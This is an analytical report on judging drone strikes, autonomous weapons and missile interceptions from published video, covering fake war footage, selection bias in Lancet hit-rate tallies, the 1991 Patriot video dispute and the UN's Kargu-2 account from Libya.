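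Human Rights Watch (2025) documented at least 45 deliberate drone attacks on civilians and civilian objects from June to December 2024, and analysed 83 videos. Its researchers interviewed 59 people and matched videos to witness accounts in eight cases, according to EA WorldView. The UN Human Rights Council (2025) published findings on the same campaign from a commission of inquiry that interviewed over 90 residents and geolocated over 120 videos. *'Human safari'*, by the Centre for Information Resilience (CIR), reports 88 verified incidents between July and October 2024. The investigations overlap in time and place and probably used some of the same clips, so their totals cannot be added together.

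The UN commission also treated the publication of the videos as evidence in itself. According to UN Geneva (2025), the investigators concluded that the repeated attacks, the widely shared videos and the posts urging residents to leave suggested a coordinated state policy to drive people out. This argument does not require the published attacks to be typical.

Geolocating footage can establish where a drone strike happened, but not whether the people hit were soldiers. A Russian volunteer unit called BARS-33 posted clips of drone strikes on what it said were Ukrainian military targets. DW's *Russia* reports that journalists traced all the clips to the town of Beryslav and the area around it.

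### Recycled, video-game and AI-generated footage

During the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, a clip that supposedly showed Iranians shooting at Israeli jets spread so widely that the Israeli military issued a denial. The clip came from the military simulation game Arma 3, and the aircraft was a Russian type that Israel does not fly, as PC Gamer pointed out. Wise (2025), in *Video game footage passed off as Iran-Israel conflict*, also reports that experts recognised game footage by its visual anomalies and the incorrect equipment it showed.

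The same thing happened when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. A clip posted on 28 February showed two jets bombing a city, and users of X added notes attributing it to the game War Thunder. PC Gamer found that it came from another game, Arma 3. A separate game clip, supposedly showing an Iranian missile attacking an American fighter jet, reached 70 million views, according to IBTimes UK's *How to Spot Fakes in Iran War Videos*.

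AI-generated material was also common. Copeland, of the BBC's verification team, reported that fake videos and satellite images of the war had collected hundreds of millions of views and were making money for their creators. TechBriefly (2026) reports that Google's SynthID tool, which looks for a hidden watermark in the output of Google's own AI products, detected alterations to a genuine satellite image of an American naval base in Bahrain. X's chatbot Grok, however, identified an AI-generated video of missiles hitting Tel Aviv as real and cited news organisations in support.

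Some visual clues that a video is AI-generated stop working as generators improve. In June 2025, PolitiFact relayed forensics specialist Hany Farid's advice that many AI videos last eight seconds or less, or consist of eight-second pieces, because Google's Veo 3 had that limit. Genuine strike clips are often just as short, and the clue becomes useless once a generator can make longer videos. Duplicated details can still expose a careless fake, as they did with an image of wrapped bodies examined in *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (Atkinson, 2026).

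An AI detector should not flag old footage with a new caption, because the footage is not AI-generated, but a search for the earliest copy may quickly show that it is old. PolitiFact notes that misrepresented footage has historically been more common than AI imagery during breaking news.

News reports on these wars describe detection tools succeeding or failing in single cases, not how often they are wrong. The error rate matters a great deal if most clips are genuine. Suppose a tool flags 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips, and that 50 of 1,000 clips are fake. It will flag 45 fakes and 95 genuine clips, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. False alarms let people dismiss real evidence. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that people were flagging real images as false within five days of the start of the 2026 war. A SynthID match is much stronger evidence than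 a guess from appearance, but a clip without the watermark could come from another company's generator.

Most of these fakes show missiles, jets and burning cities, which attract viewers. A military unit with hundreds of genuine recordings has less need to fake a drone strike, since it can choose the best ones.

### Boxes around targets and lost video signals

Many strike clips have a box around the target. Detection software draws such boxes, but so does tracking software, which puts one around an object the operator has marked and keeps it there as the object moves. An editor can also add one later to help viewers see a distant vehicle. Viewers may take the box as proof that AI found the target, but the box alone doesn't show this.

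The timing of a box is the most useful clue to its origin. If boxes appear around several vehicles before anyone has moved the crosshair, software probably detected them. If a single box appears just after the crosshair settles on a truck, the operator probably marked it. A box that stays sharp while interference breaks up the picture was probably added on the ground, by the control station or an editor. Editors often cut the moment when the box first appears.

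Identifying the weapon in a clip is not enough to establish whether the target was marked automatically. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, reports that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months and that the Hornet can detect, track and engage targets autonomously with AI-enabled optical tracking. A box in a Hornet clip could therefore be automatic, but to establish this, the clip would also have to show that the crew had not marked the target themselves.

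The same problem affects Russian clips that promote the Lancet's AI. In May 2026, www1.ru's *"Lancet" with AI destroyed Western equipment, including the Swedish-British BvS 10 "Viking"* (2026) described a compilation of 13 strikes by Lancets with a guidance and target-recognition system called IRRA. The targets included a tank, two radar stations and three pickup trucks carrying personnel. The footage, if genuine, shows that Lancets hit these targets but not that the software recognised any of them, because an operator who found and marked the target on screen could produce almost the same pictures.

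The markings in a clip can come from the aircraft filming the attack rather than from the weapon. 19FortyFive describes a clip in which the Kub, another Russian loitering munition, dives towards two howitzers. A reticle highlights one howitzer, but the Kub passes well above it and corrects its course too late. The Kub itself is visible in the clip, so another aircraft presumably filmed the attack, and the reticle was on that aircraft's display.

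A video that ends in static is also ambiguous. The drone may have hit the target, an enemy jammer may have cut the signal, or an editor may have stopped the clip there. FPV drones also often lose their radio link as they descend behind trees or buildings. In Jajcay's records, 43% of flights hit the intended target and exploded, enemy jamming brought down 31%, and in about 10% the drone hit but the warhead failed. The operator's picture could end in static in all three cases.

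Footage from a second drone can show whether a strike succeeded if it runs long enough. Josh Brooks, a former US marine who writes for the combat-footage site Funker530, notes that reconnaissance video of Lancet strikes often stops before the damage is visible, which he takes as a sign that the strike failed. He gives no failure rate, but his reasoning is sound, because a unit with footage of a burning howitzer would normally want to include it.

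Lost signals make autonomy especially hard to study from combat footage. Ukrainska Pravda reports that Ukrainian manufacturers are adding automatic guidance based on machine vision, in case a drone loses its signal on the final stretch. In such an attack, the operator's video would stop just as the software took over. The released footage might therefore show only the part of the flight that a person steered, even though software guided the drone to impact.

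### How selective publication raises the apparent hit rate

Authentication cannot correct for the choice of which strikes to publish, but a simple formula shows how large the effect can be. Let *p* be the true share of strikes that succeed, *a* the probability that a unit publishes a success, and *b* the probability that it publishes a failure. Out of *N* strikes, the unit publishes *Npa* successes and *N*(1 − *p*)*b* failures. Dividing the first number by the second gives the odds of success among the published strikes:

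published odds = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *a* / *b*

The odds of success in published footage equal the true odds multiplied by *a*/*b*, where *a* is the share of successes that a unit publishes and *b* is the share of failures. Suppose 40% of 1,000 strikes succeed, and the unit publishes half of its successes and 5% of its failures. It then posts 200 of the 400 successes and 30 of the 600 failures. Someone who watched every clip would see a hit rate of 200 out of 230, or 87%.

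Only the ratio of *a* to *b* affects this percentage. A secretive unit that published 1% of its successes and 0.1% of its failures would produce the same 87%, though from far fewer clips. More footage lets an analyst measure the success rate in published clips more precisely, but it does not bring that rate closer to the true one.

Published footage could overstate a team's hit rate. If a team with the 43% hit rate in Jajcay's records were seven times as likely to publish a hit as a miss, 84% of its published strikes would be hits. Jajcay writes that the impressive strikes people see on social media are "rare exceptions". In most of his team's flights, the drone attacked a target that another weapon had already hit, which viewers of a short clip might not realise.

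### The public tallies of Lancet strikes

Readers can try the formula on real videos using two public collections. Oryx, an open-source site that documents equipment losses, listed the results of published Lancet and Kub strikes on Ukrainian equipment until early March 2023. Oryx (2022) counted 113 hits and 41 misses, a hit rate of 73%. It listed strikes on six decoys separately, two of them Russian. Evidently, the Russian side either was willing to post some failures or had not recognised them as failures.

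Oryx then stopped counting misses but kept adding hits to its list of Ukrainian losses. Anyone using only the later entries would find a hit rate of 100%, because Oryx had filtered the footage a second time.

LostArmour, a pro-Russian website, has the larger collection. According to www1.ru's *Lancet kamikaze drones successfully hit targets in 77% of cases* (2025), LostArmour had recorded 2,806 Lancet strikes by January 2025. It classed 738 targets as destroyed and 1,444 as damaged, a total of 2,182 hits. Another 417 strikes had no "objective control", the Russian military's term for recorded confirmation of the result. The article doesn't explain the remaining 207, which were presumably misses.

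The headline hit rate of 77% counts all 624 strikes without a confirmed hit as failures. Excluding the 417 unconfirmed strikes raises the rate to 91%. The table shows what the true hit rate would be under each method for various publication ratios, assuming that the other 207 strikes were misses and that LostArmour judged the damage correctly.

| *a*/*b* | True hit rate, counting all 624 as failures | True hit rate, leaving out the 417 |
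|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 91% |
| 2 | 64% | 84% |
| 5 | 41% | 68% |
| 10 | 26% | 51% |
| 20 | 15% | 35% |

Nobody outside the Russian forces knows which row is right. But if units are at least as likely to publish a hit as a miss, the published rate is an upper limit on the true one. Knowing the number of launches would also set limits on the true rate, without any guess about *a*/*b*. If Russia had launched 5,000 Lancets, for example, at least 2,182 would have hit and at least 207 would have missed, so the true hit rate would be between 44% and 96%.

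Both limits depend on the damage assessments, some of which are doubtful. In Charter 97's *Russian Lancet Attacks AFU Howitzer But 'Fails' When Explodes* (2022), Ukrainian soldiers show a howitzer that a Lancet had struck and say the only damage was a flat tyre. *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*, from the London defence institute RUSI, quotes an officer who had seen his gun "destroyed" several times online although it still worked. Ukrainian crews also have reasons to play down their losses, but they can show the gun as evidence.

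According to Isegoria's *The Lancet operates in a hunter-killer team* (2025), many of LostArmour's videos show several strikes on the same target, so the number of strikes differs from the number of targets.

ZALA itself uses such figures less carefully. In *From artillery to the navy*, it announces that open sources had recorded more than 4,000 Lancet uses and that these had "destroyed" more than 1,070 towed howitzers. In the January 2025 tally, howitzers were the target in 760 of 2,806 strikes, or 27%. The same share of 4,000 is about 1,080, close to the number that ZALA says its weapon destroyed. The company therefore probably counted every howitzer that a Lancet attacked as destroyed, including those it only damaged or missed.

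### Comparisons between weapons and periods

If the publication ratio is the same for two groups of strikes, dividing one group's published odds by the other's cancels it out. The result equals the ratio of the true odds, though both hit rates remain unknown.

Oryx's list contains 110 hits and 33 misses for the Lancet, and 3 hits and 7 misses for the Kub. The Lancet's published odds of a hit are nearly eight times the Kub's. If the publication ratio (how much more likely a hit is to be published than a miss) was the same for both weapons, the Lancet's true odds were also nearly eight times the Kub's. However, the list has only ten Kub strikes, and the ratio may well have differed. Oryx notes that the Lancet's camera always films the effect on the target, whereas the Kub lacks camera guidance, so a Kub unit might not have footage to choose from.

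LostArmour's figures allow a comparison over time. ZALA's *1,000 Lancets* reports that 84% of the first 1,000 published uses, up to January 2024, damaged or destroyed the target. Subtracting these from the total a year later leaves 1,806 uses and about 1,342 hits, a rate of 74%. The odds of a hit among published uses therefore fell by about 45%. If the likelihood of publishing a hit relative to a miss stayed the same, and LostArmour's method of classification did not change, the true odds fell by the same proportion. The true hit rate could have dropped from 70% to 56%, for example, or from 40% to 27%.

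Ukrainian crews' use of nets, decoys and jamming is a plausible cause. But Russian units may also have become more willing to publish unclear results, or LostArmour may have become stricter about what it counted as a hit. The figures alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

Comparing the number of clips is riskier than comparing hit rates. The number depends on how many weapons a force launches and on the share of all strikes it publishes, so a stable *a*/*b* is not enough. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans report that LostArmour recorded 898 Lancet uses in 2022 and 2023 combined and just over 1,800 in 2024. Shephard Media's *Russia reaches new monthly record for Lancet use in Ukraine* interprets the peak in May 2024 as a sign of larger stocks or faster production. This interpretation is reasonable given the steep rise, especially since a Ukrainian artillery officer told Reuters at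 the time that he had never seen so many Lancets.

Conflict Intelligence Team's *Restrictions on the use of Western weaponry on Russian soil* (2024) provides a partial check on LostArmour's count of 108 Lancet strikes in the Kharkiv region in May. An independent researcher had attributed at least 16 damaged or destroyed pieces of equipment on the Kharkiv front to Lancets by 28 May, and the team geolocated 15 more strike videos there. The region is larger than that part of the front, and the researcher left out strikes that did no damage, so the gap does not show that LostArmour invented strikes. The independent counts confirm that there were many strikes, but they do not confirm the total of 108.

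A fall in the number of clips is hard to interpret. By the second half of November 2024, LostArmour had recorded only 24 Lancet strikes that month. Isegoria attributes the decline to Ukrainian interceptors, which were shooting down the reconnaissance drones that find the targets. The same drones film the strikes, so losing them could reduce both the number of attacks and the share with footage to publish.

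Kaushal and Cranny-Evans used the LostArmour counts to test whether Lancets had replaced some Russian shelling. In three sectors, weeks with more recorded Lancet strikes tended to have less shelling, with correlations of around −0.3. When they tested whether the Lancet strikes came first, the effect was not statistically significant. Their method also assumes that the number of published clips rose and fell with the number of launches, and the November decline gives some reason to doubt this.

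Armed forces hold far more footage than they publish. Hale (2026), in *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used*, reports that Enabled Intelligence will train AI on 500,000 hours of drone video from the war. By comparison, one-minute clips of all the roughly 4,000 publicly recorded Lancet strikes would total about 67 hours. The training footage covers other drones and probably much routine surveillance, so it cannot supply the missing Lancet strikes. But a researcher with access to one unit's complete archive could compare it with the unit's Telegram channel and calculate *a* and *b* directly.

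## Television footage of Patriot interceptions in the 1991 Gulf War

During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired modified Scud ballistic missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot missiles were launched to intercept them. Television crews filmed many of the attempted interceptions, often from their hotels. Unlike a military unit that posts video of its own drone strikes, the crews had no reason to hide the weapon's misses. Lewis and Postol (1993), two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used the footage in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* to argue that the Patriot had rarely, if ever, destroyed a Scud's warhead. The US Army and the manufacturer, Raytheon, disputed this, and the case is probably the best-documented attempt to judge an automated weapon from press video.

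### How a Patriot battery engaged a Scud

The Army developed the Patriot to shoot down aircraft and later adapted it to attack short-range ballistic missiles. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) explains how it worked. A battery had a radar, a control station and eight launchers with four missiles each. The radar tracked the incoming missile, and a computer guided the interceptor to meet it almost head-on. A small radar on the interceptor set off a warhead that scattered 50-gram metal pellets, lethal within about five to ten metres, so the interceptor did not have to hit its target. An interceptor that found no target destroyed itself after a short delay, so spectators saw an explosion in the sky either way.

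According to course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a tactical control officer in the control station identified targets and decided whether to engage them, and an assistant fired the missile. This kept the crew in the loop. The crew could also put the system in automatic mode, in which they were on the loop and the computer launched interceptors unless someone intervened.

Iraq had roughly doubled the Scud's range, to about 600 km, by lengthening its fuel tanks and shrinking its warhead. These changes made the missile faster and less stable. It usually broke up as it fell, and some spiralled, so the Patriot's radar had to pick out the warhead from the debris. The Army fired 158 Patriots. Lewis and Postol cite a count in which about 47 were fired at debris and 24 were launched accidentally at empty sky, which leaves about 87 fired at Scuds.

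### Official success rates

The Army repeatedly lowered its claims. The table combines figures from Sullivan and colleagues with those in the House Committee on Government Operations' *Performance of the Patriot Missile System* (1992).

| Date | Claimed success rate |
|---|---|
| During the war | 100% |
| March 1991 | 96% (45 of 47 Scuds) |
| May 1991 | 69% (80% in Saudi Arabia, 50% in Israel) |
| April 1992 | 59% (70% in Saudi Arabia, 40% in Israel) |

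The Army counted an engagement as a "success" if the Patriot destroyed the Scud's warhead, but also if it disabled the Scud or pushed it off course, so that it landed outside the protected area. In April 1992 the Army claimed to have destroyed 52% of the warheads it engaged, but had high confidence in only 25%.

The early claims were wrong partly because the Patriot's display misled its crews. When an interceptor exploded near the target's predicted position, the system reported a "probable kill". The House committee found that the fuse could go off at up to six times the distance needed to destroy a warhead, and the computer would still record a probable kill. The Israeli defence analyst Reuven Pedatzur testified that on the first day Patriots operated in Israel, batteries reported hits on warheads that then exploded on the ground.

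The Army had few records that might have corrected these reports. It did not film the engagements, and it used digital data recorders in only three of about 47. Sullivan and colleagues write that the Army apparently feared the recorders would cause malfunctions.

### Measuring a miss on a television screen

Lewis and Postol analysed 33 attempts to intercept Scuds in 18 engagements (an engagement includes every Patriot fired at one Scud). They used uncut tapes from ABC News and a Washington station where they could. They also used news broadcasts, including a collection that Raytheon had given Congress. In most cases they did not know the camera's exact position or lens, and the camera was usually handheld.

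At night, a Patriot was visible until its motor burned out, about 12 seconds after launch, and then again only when it exploded. Air resistance stopped the fireball within milliseconds, so Lewis and Postol could use it as a fixed point in the sky to correct for the camera's movement. The Scud was visible because it glowed as it fell.

The main difficulty with the footage was its frame rate of 30 frames a second. A Scud falling at 2,000 metres a second moved about 67 metres between frames, while the fireball from an exploding Patriot stayed where it was. If a Patriot exploded right beside a Scud just after one frame, the next frame would show the fireball about 67 metres behind the Scud, so a perfect interception could look like a miss.

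Lewis and Postol dealt with this by measuring two distances on the screen. One was the gap between the Scud and the centre of the fireball, in the first frame that showed the fireball. The other was how far the Scud moved from one frame to the next. Let *N* be the first distance divided by the second, and let *x* be the fraction of a frame that passed between the explosion and the first picture of it. If the fireball appears behind the Scud on its path, then

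true miss distance = 67 metres × |*N* − *x*|, with *x* between 0 and 1

When *N* is 1, the true distance could be anything from zero to 67 metres, so the video cannot show whether the Patriot hit or missed. When *N* is 3, the Patriot missed by at least 134 metres, more than ten times the lethal range of its pellets. Lewis and Postol called an attempt a "clear miss" only if *N* was at least about 3, and on average it was about 10.

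Readers can estimate one miss distance by measuring the printed video frames with a ruler. On 26 January, the first of two Patriots fired at a Scud over Riyadh exploded about 6 mm behind it in the printed frame. The Scud took nine frames to move another 6 mm, so the Patriot missed by about the distance the Scud travelled in nine frames, roughly 540 to 600 metres. Lewis and Postol assume a slightly faster Scud and estimate 630 metres.

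If the Patriot's fireball covered the Scud, the analysts watched what came out of the fireball and looked for an explosion on the ground, rather than estimating a distance. An overlap did not prove a hit, because the fireballs looked about 100 metres wide on the night-time footage, far wider than the lethal range of the pellets.

The second Patriot fired on 26 January produced such an overlap. The warhead emerged apparently unaffected, fell for another 11 seconds and exploded. Lewis and Postol inferred from a congressman's remarks that the Army had counted this engagement as a success.

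The previous night's footage probably shows a real hit. A Patriot exploded over Riyadh about 9.3 seconds after launch, and the Scud came out of the fireball brighter, flared 0.2 seconds later and faded. But the cameras recorded a flash on the ground 127 frames, or 4.23 seconds, after the Patriot exploded. A warhead that took that long to fall would have started at an altitude of about 2.5 km, which the Patriot could have reached in 9.3 seconds. The Patriot had apparently torn up the missile's body but left the warhead intact.

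Lewis and Postol counted 25 clear misses and eight overlaps. In every overlap, they saw the warhead continue, an explosion on the ground, or both. They found no unambiguous evidence that a Patriot had destroyed any warhead. They concluded that the success rate was very low, "possibly even zero", but did not claim to know the true rate.

### Objections to the method

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who testified to Congress, argued that slow cameras would nearly always show the Patriot exploding too late, behind its target. This is true of successful interceptions, but it can only explain a gap of about the distance moved between one frame and the next. Zimmerman also tried to estimate the miss distances by comparing them with the size of the fireball. He assumed the fireball was about eight metres wide, which made most of the apparent misses look too small to judge. In 1993 he accepted that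 the fireballs on the videos were much larger and withdrew that analysis.

Critics also pointed out that a single camera gives a flat picture of events in three dimensions. A camera filming at 30 degrees to the Scud's path would show the missile's 67 metres of movement as about 33. It would also halve the apparent gap between the Scud and a fireball on that path, so *N* would stay the same. If the fireball was well to one side of the path, the Patriot missed anyway. *N* can become very large when a Scud is coming almost straight at the camera, because the Scud hardly moves on the screen. But if a Patriot had been close enough to destroy that Scud, the fireball would have hidden the Scud for several frames, and Lewis and Postol would have classified the attempt as an overlap.

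A more serious objection is that the video analysts might have followed the wrong object, because they assumed that the fastest piece of a broken-up Scud was the warhead. Sullivan and colleagues checked this assumption against the time the piece took to reach the ground. From about 11 km up, a warhead would take about 10 seconds to fall, while a fuel tank or a piece of the body would take 25 to 50. The times in the videos fit a warhead, but one of the six reviewers still had reservations about the identification.

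Zimmerman suggested that the flashes on the ground might come from burning fuel or the force of impact. Sullivan and colleagues found this unconvincing, because the warhead would normally have separated from the fuel tanks, and six of the 18 flashes coincided with extensive damage. The Army also reported recovering only three unexploded warheads from Scuds that Patriots had engaged, so any others that reached the ground intact must have exploded there.

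The three unexploded warheads remain a weak point in the video evidence, because a distant camera cannot show whether a Patriot pellet damaged a fuse. The Army credited the Patriot with disabling all three, but Iraq's missiles were badly made, and a Scud that landed in Israel before any Patriot was operational there also failed to explode. Lewis and Postol acknowledged that in a few cases the videos could not rule out such damage, though they thought it unlikely.

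Some critics noted that crews usually fired at least two Patriots at each Scud, so even a perfect defence would produce many misses. The 25 misses in 33 attempts should therefore not be read as a failure rate of 76%, because failure depends on how many Scuds got through. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article*, Raytheon engineers and Zimmerman argued that the criteria for success would "virtually guarantee 100% 'failure'". This goes too far, because a successful interception would have looked different from a miss, with an overlap, no fast object coming out of it and no explosion on the ground. But in several engagements the camera stopped following the Scud before it landed, and Lewis and Postol scored these as failures because they saw no sign of another interceptor.

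### What the auditors found

GAO, Congress's audit agency, criticised both sides. Its *Operation Desert Storm* (Davis, 1992) told Congress in April 1992 that the documents behind the Army's claims did not support them. One was a spreadsheet that an Army office had compiled during the war, largely from telephone calls, to keep itself informed. In some of the spreadsheet's supporting records, Patriot crews reported destroying more warheads than the number of missiles Iraq had launched.

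The other was a draft report on ground damage, which covered only about a third of the engagements in Saudi Arabia. A single engineer visited the sites during a 24-day stay, days or weeks after the impacts, when people had often filled in the craters and removed the debris. If nobody had found damage from a warhead, the draft assumed that the Patriot had destroyed it, although some units had not looked for damage. The draft also included a photograph of a "disabled warhead" that was a fuel tank.

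The Army then revised its assessment, and GAO examined the engagements in which the Army was most confident. *Operation Desert Storm*, GAO's September 1992 report, found strong evidence of a destroyed or disabled warhead in about 9% of engagements, or roughly four Scuds, and weaker evidence in another 16%. The 9% is only the share of engagements with strong evidence of success, though people sometimes treat it as the Patriot's hit rate. The report's main conclusion was that the data needed to calculate a hit rate did not exist.

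The strong evidence included a report of a Scud with Patriot fragments or fragment holes in it, but Lewis and Postol wrote that the Army had never recovered a Patriot fragment from an unexploded warhead. Sullivan and colleagues could not settle the disagreement from the public record. If the report was accurate, the Patriot may have disabled one or two warheads in ways that television could not show.

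In early October, GAO's letter *Postol's Video Analysis* (1992) concluded that the television footage could not show how many Scuds the Patriot had hit. It cited the frame rate, the single viewpoint and the possibility that broadcasters had spliced together different engagements. GAO had not done a technical review of the videos and relied on experts, some of whom worked for the Army or the defence industry. The letter does not compare the uncertainty from the frame rate with the distances by which the Patriots missed.

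Splicing made it hard to tell whether consecutive shots showed the same engagement, though other records sometimes settled the question. One Riyadh clip cuts from a Patriot's explosion to an explosion on the ground. Iraq fired only one Scud at the city that day, so both explosions must belong to the same engagement.

### Could the missing engagements have been successes?

The television footage was not a random sample. Clouds hid some engagements, editors kept the parts they found most interesting, and Lewis and Postol had no footage from King Khalid Military City, a major target in the Saudi desert. If the Patriot did better where nobody was filming, the videos would make it look worse than it was.

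Lewis and Postol later applied their method to 12 more engagements in which no camera had captured the Scud and the Patriot's explosion together. They relied mainly on flashes and damage on the ground. This brought the total to 27 to 29 engagements, because two clips might duplicate others. Lewis and Postol scored 26 to 28 of these as failures.

The videos showed enough failures that Sullivan and colleagues could compare them with the Army's claims without assuming that the footage was typical. The Patriot had engaged about 44 Scuds. A success rate of 59% would mean 26 successes and 18 failures, but even the lowest video count has 26 failures. Even if every other engagement had succeeded, the rate would have been 18 out of 44, or 41%. Selective publication of drone strikes is harder to correct for because outsiders do not know how many launches there were.

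The margin is smaller if only engagements with a ground flash or extensive damage count as failures. That leaves 19 failures, which would allow a success rate of up to 57%. The total of 44 engagements is also uncertain by about two. If there were 46, the Army's rate would imply 19 failures, and the contradiction would disappear. But the other 27 engagements would then all have to be successes, which is very unlikely.

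Sullivan and colleagues had formed a panel for the American Physical Society and studied the question for years, though they did not measure the tapes. They concluded that the method was sound and that the Army should have used the footage. They wanted to combine it with the Army's classified records, but the Defense Department declined the society's offer of a joint study in 1994. Israeli evidence also supports the critics. Pedatzur testified that Israeli officers credited the Patriot with hitting only one warhead and perhaps damaging two others.

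### What the cameras missed inside the control station

The videos were better evidence of whether a warhead reached the ground than the crew's own display. They contain almost no evidence of what the crews decided, because a Patriot rising over Riyadh looks the same whether an officer approved the launch or the computer fired automatically.

On 25 January, a camera filmed a Patriot flying a low arc and exploding on the ground in or near Tel Aviv. The next day, the batteries in Israel switched from automatic to semiautomatic mode so that they could fire only at the fastest object to emerge from a breakup. This was a major change in the operators' role, and Lewis and Postol learned of it from written sources, not from the footage. Reports of Patriots crashing in this way stopped after 25 January, but the crews' new role is not the only possible explanation, because programmers had also raised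 the minimum altitude for interceptions.

Footage of a battery that did not fire is just as hard to interpret. On 25 February, a Scud struck an American barracks in Dhahran, and no Patriot engaged it. A camera recorded the explosion, but the footage could not show whether the crew had held fire, the crew had failed to notice the missile, or the system had failed. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to the software. A timing error had grown during more than 100 hours of continuous operation, until the system was searching the wrong part of the sky.

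Better evidence about the crews came from video cameras that recorded the panels and screens in a few control stations. Those recordings could have been synchronised with the television footage to show what the operators saw before a launch and whether the display indicated a kill while the warhead was still falling. They became part of the Army's database, which remained classified.

The Army added data recorders to the Patriot after the 1991 war. In 2003, officials announced that the system had "successfully engaged" all nine Iraqi missiles it had attacked, though a Patriot also shot down a British fighter that year (Los Angeles Times 2003). According to Government Executive's *Army claims perfect missile interception record in Iraq war* (2003), "successfully engaged" meant that the Patriot had attacked the missiles and that none had caused damage. By that definition, an interceptor could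 miss and still count as a success if the missile landed in empty desert. This time, however, officials said that any conclusion about actual hits would have to wait for an analysis of the radar data.

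## Reports and wreckage from alleged autonomous attacks

Since 2021, UN experts, manufacturers and journalists have described several attacks in which a drone supposedly chose its own target. The best-known cases involve the Turkish Kargu-2 in Libya in 2020, the Russian KUB-BLA in Ukraine in 2022, and a Russian Molniya drone that killed three civilians in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Outsiders have a fairly good idea of which weapon was involved in each case, but they know much less about how it found its target.

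### Four explanations for one explosion

A drone that explodes beside a vehicle could have got there in four ways. A pilot may have steered it by camera until impact. The crew may have entered coordinates before launch, in which case the drone flew to that point regardless of what was there. An operator may have marked the vehicle on a screen and let terminal guidance steer the drone the rest of the way. Or the crew may have sent the drone to an area and let its software pick the target. Under the Pentagon's definition, the weapon is autonomous only if it picks the target itself.

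Zachary Kallenborn, a drone-warfare researcher who helped bring the Libyan case to public attention, told The Verge that a Kargu-2 used autonomously "will look exactly like a Kargu-2 used manually". Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints the article by James Vincent. Kallenborn is right about the drone's appearance, but its target, radio signals and wreckage can still rule out some explanations of an attack. The table shows which explanations each observation would allow.

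| Observation | Piloted to impact | Preset coordinates | Marked by an operator | Picked by software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone hits a fixed object | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Drone follows a moving vehicle | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Wreck has no camera or other sensor for finding targets | no | yes | no | no |
| Drone had no link to an operator at any point in the flight | no | yes | only if marked before launch | yes |
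| Memory contains categories of target | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Log shows that software picked the object it attacked | no | no | no | yes |

Attacks on buildings, fuel tanks and parked vehicles are the least informative, because all four methods work against them. Target categories stored in the drone's memory make it more likely that software chose the target, but they do not prove it, because a crew may leave recognition software switched off or use it only to draw boxes on the operator's screen.

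A drone with no control link at impact may still have been flown by a pilot earlier, because terminal guidance is designed to complete an attack after the link is lost. To rule out a pilot, an investigator has to establish that there was no link at any point in the flight. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable through which the pilot sees and steers. These drones need no control antenna and emit no radio signal, so the investigator also has to look for a cable spool.

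One flight can combine several methods. A drone might fly to preset coordinates and only then begin to search, so it helps to ask whether the crew itself chose a district, a building or a particular vehicle.

### The UN Panel's two paragraphs on Libya

The UN's Panel of Experts on Libya monitors an arms embargo for the Security Council. The dispute over the Kargu-2 arose from two paragraphs in the panel's 548-page report of March 2021. The paragraphs describe an offensive that the internationally recognised government in Tripoli announced on 27 March 2020 against the forces of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar.

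According to the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), convoys and retreating fighters were "hunted down and remotely engaged" by armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", and by other loitering munitions. The Panel wrote that the autonomous systems were programmed to attack "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". It called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability.

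The Panel's use of "or" leaves open whether a Kargu-2 or an ordinary armed drone, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, hit any given convoy. A weapon that does not require a data link may still have had one. Drones that fly to preset coordinates or close in on a target marked by an operator do not need a link either. Only the word "find" suggests that the software picked the target, and the Panel does not explain what the drone could find. It gives no date, place or victim for any attack by a Kargu-2, and does not say who operated the drones.

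In context, the "significant casualties" in the second paragraph are losses of Haftar's Pantsir air defence systems, even when their crews relied on cameras to avoid jamming. Readers easily take the phrase to mean people. Vincent's article in The Verge, otherwise one of the more careful, attributes the casualties to Haftar's forces. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the Panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone.

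The Panel's evidence is hard to assess because one footnote covers its whole account of how the war developed. The footnote lists confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, social media commentary and the Panel's own analysis, without linking any of them to the sentence about programming. The Panel also refers to an annex on the Kargu-2, a one-page infographic in a series documenting arms deliveries. The annex supports the claim that the weapon reached Libya, but not that it chose its targets.

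The UN Panel of Experts on Libya was much more thorough on other matters. To show that the cargo ship Bana had carried weapons to Tripoli, it cited written testimony from three crew members, photographs taken on board and the ship's tracking data. It also graded some findings as "almost certain" or "highly probable", but it did not grade the statement about programming. The Panel probably gave the programming less attention because its mandate concerned the arms embargo, which supplying a Kargu-2 broke however the drone found its targets. Turkey, which the Panel held responsible for the delivery, had not properly answered its enquiries about arms shipments.

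Kallenborn wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that if anyone had died in an autonomous attack, it would probably be the first known killing by an AI-based autonomous weapon. He told The Verge that the Panel's text "heavily implies" the use of machine learning. But in George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he acknowledged that nobody knew whether a crew had used the drone autonomously against people, only that the drone was capable of it. The evidence for that capability came largely from STM's advertising.

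Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, accepted that a crew could use a Kargu-2 autonomously but did not accept that one had done so. He pointed out that howitzers and long-range missiles were also used in the fighting, which made it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

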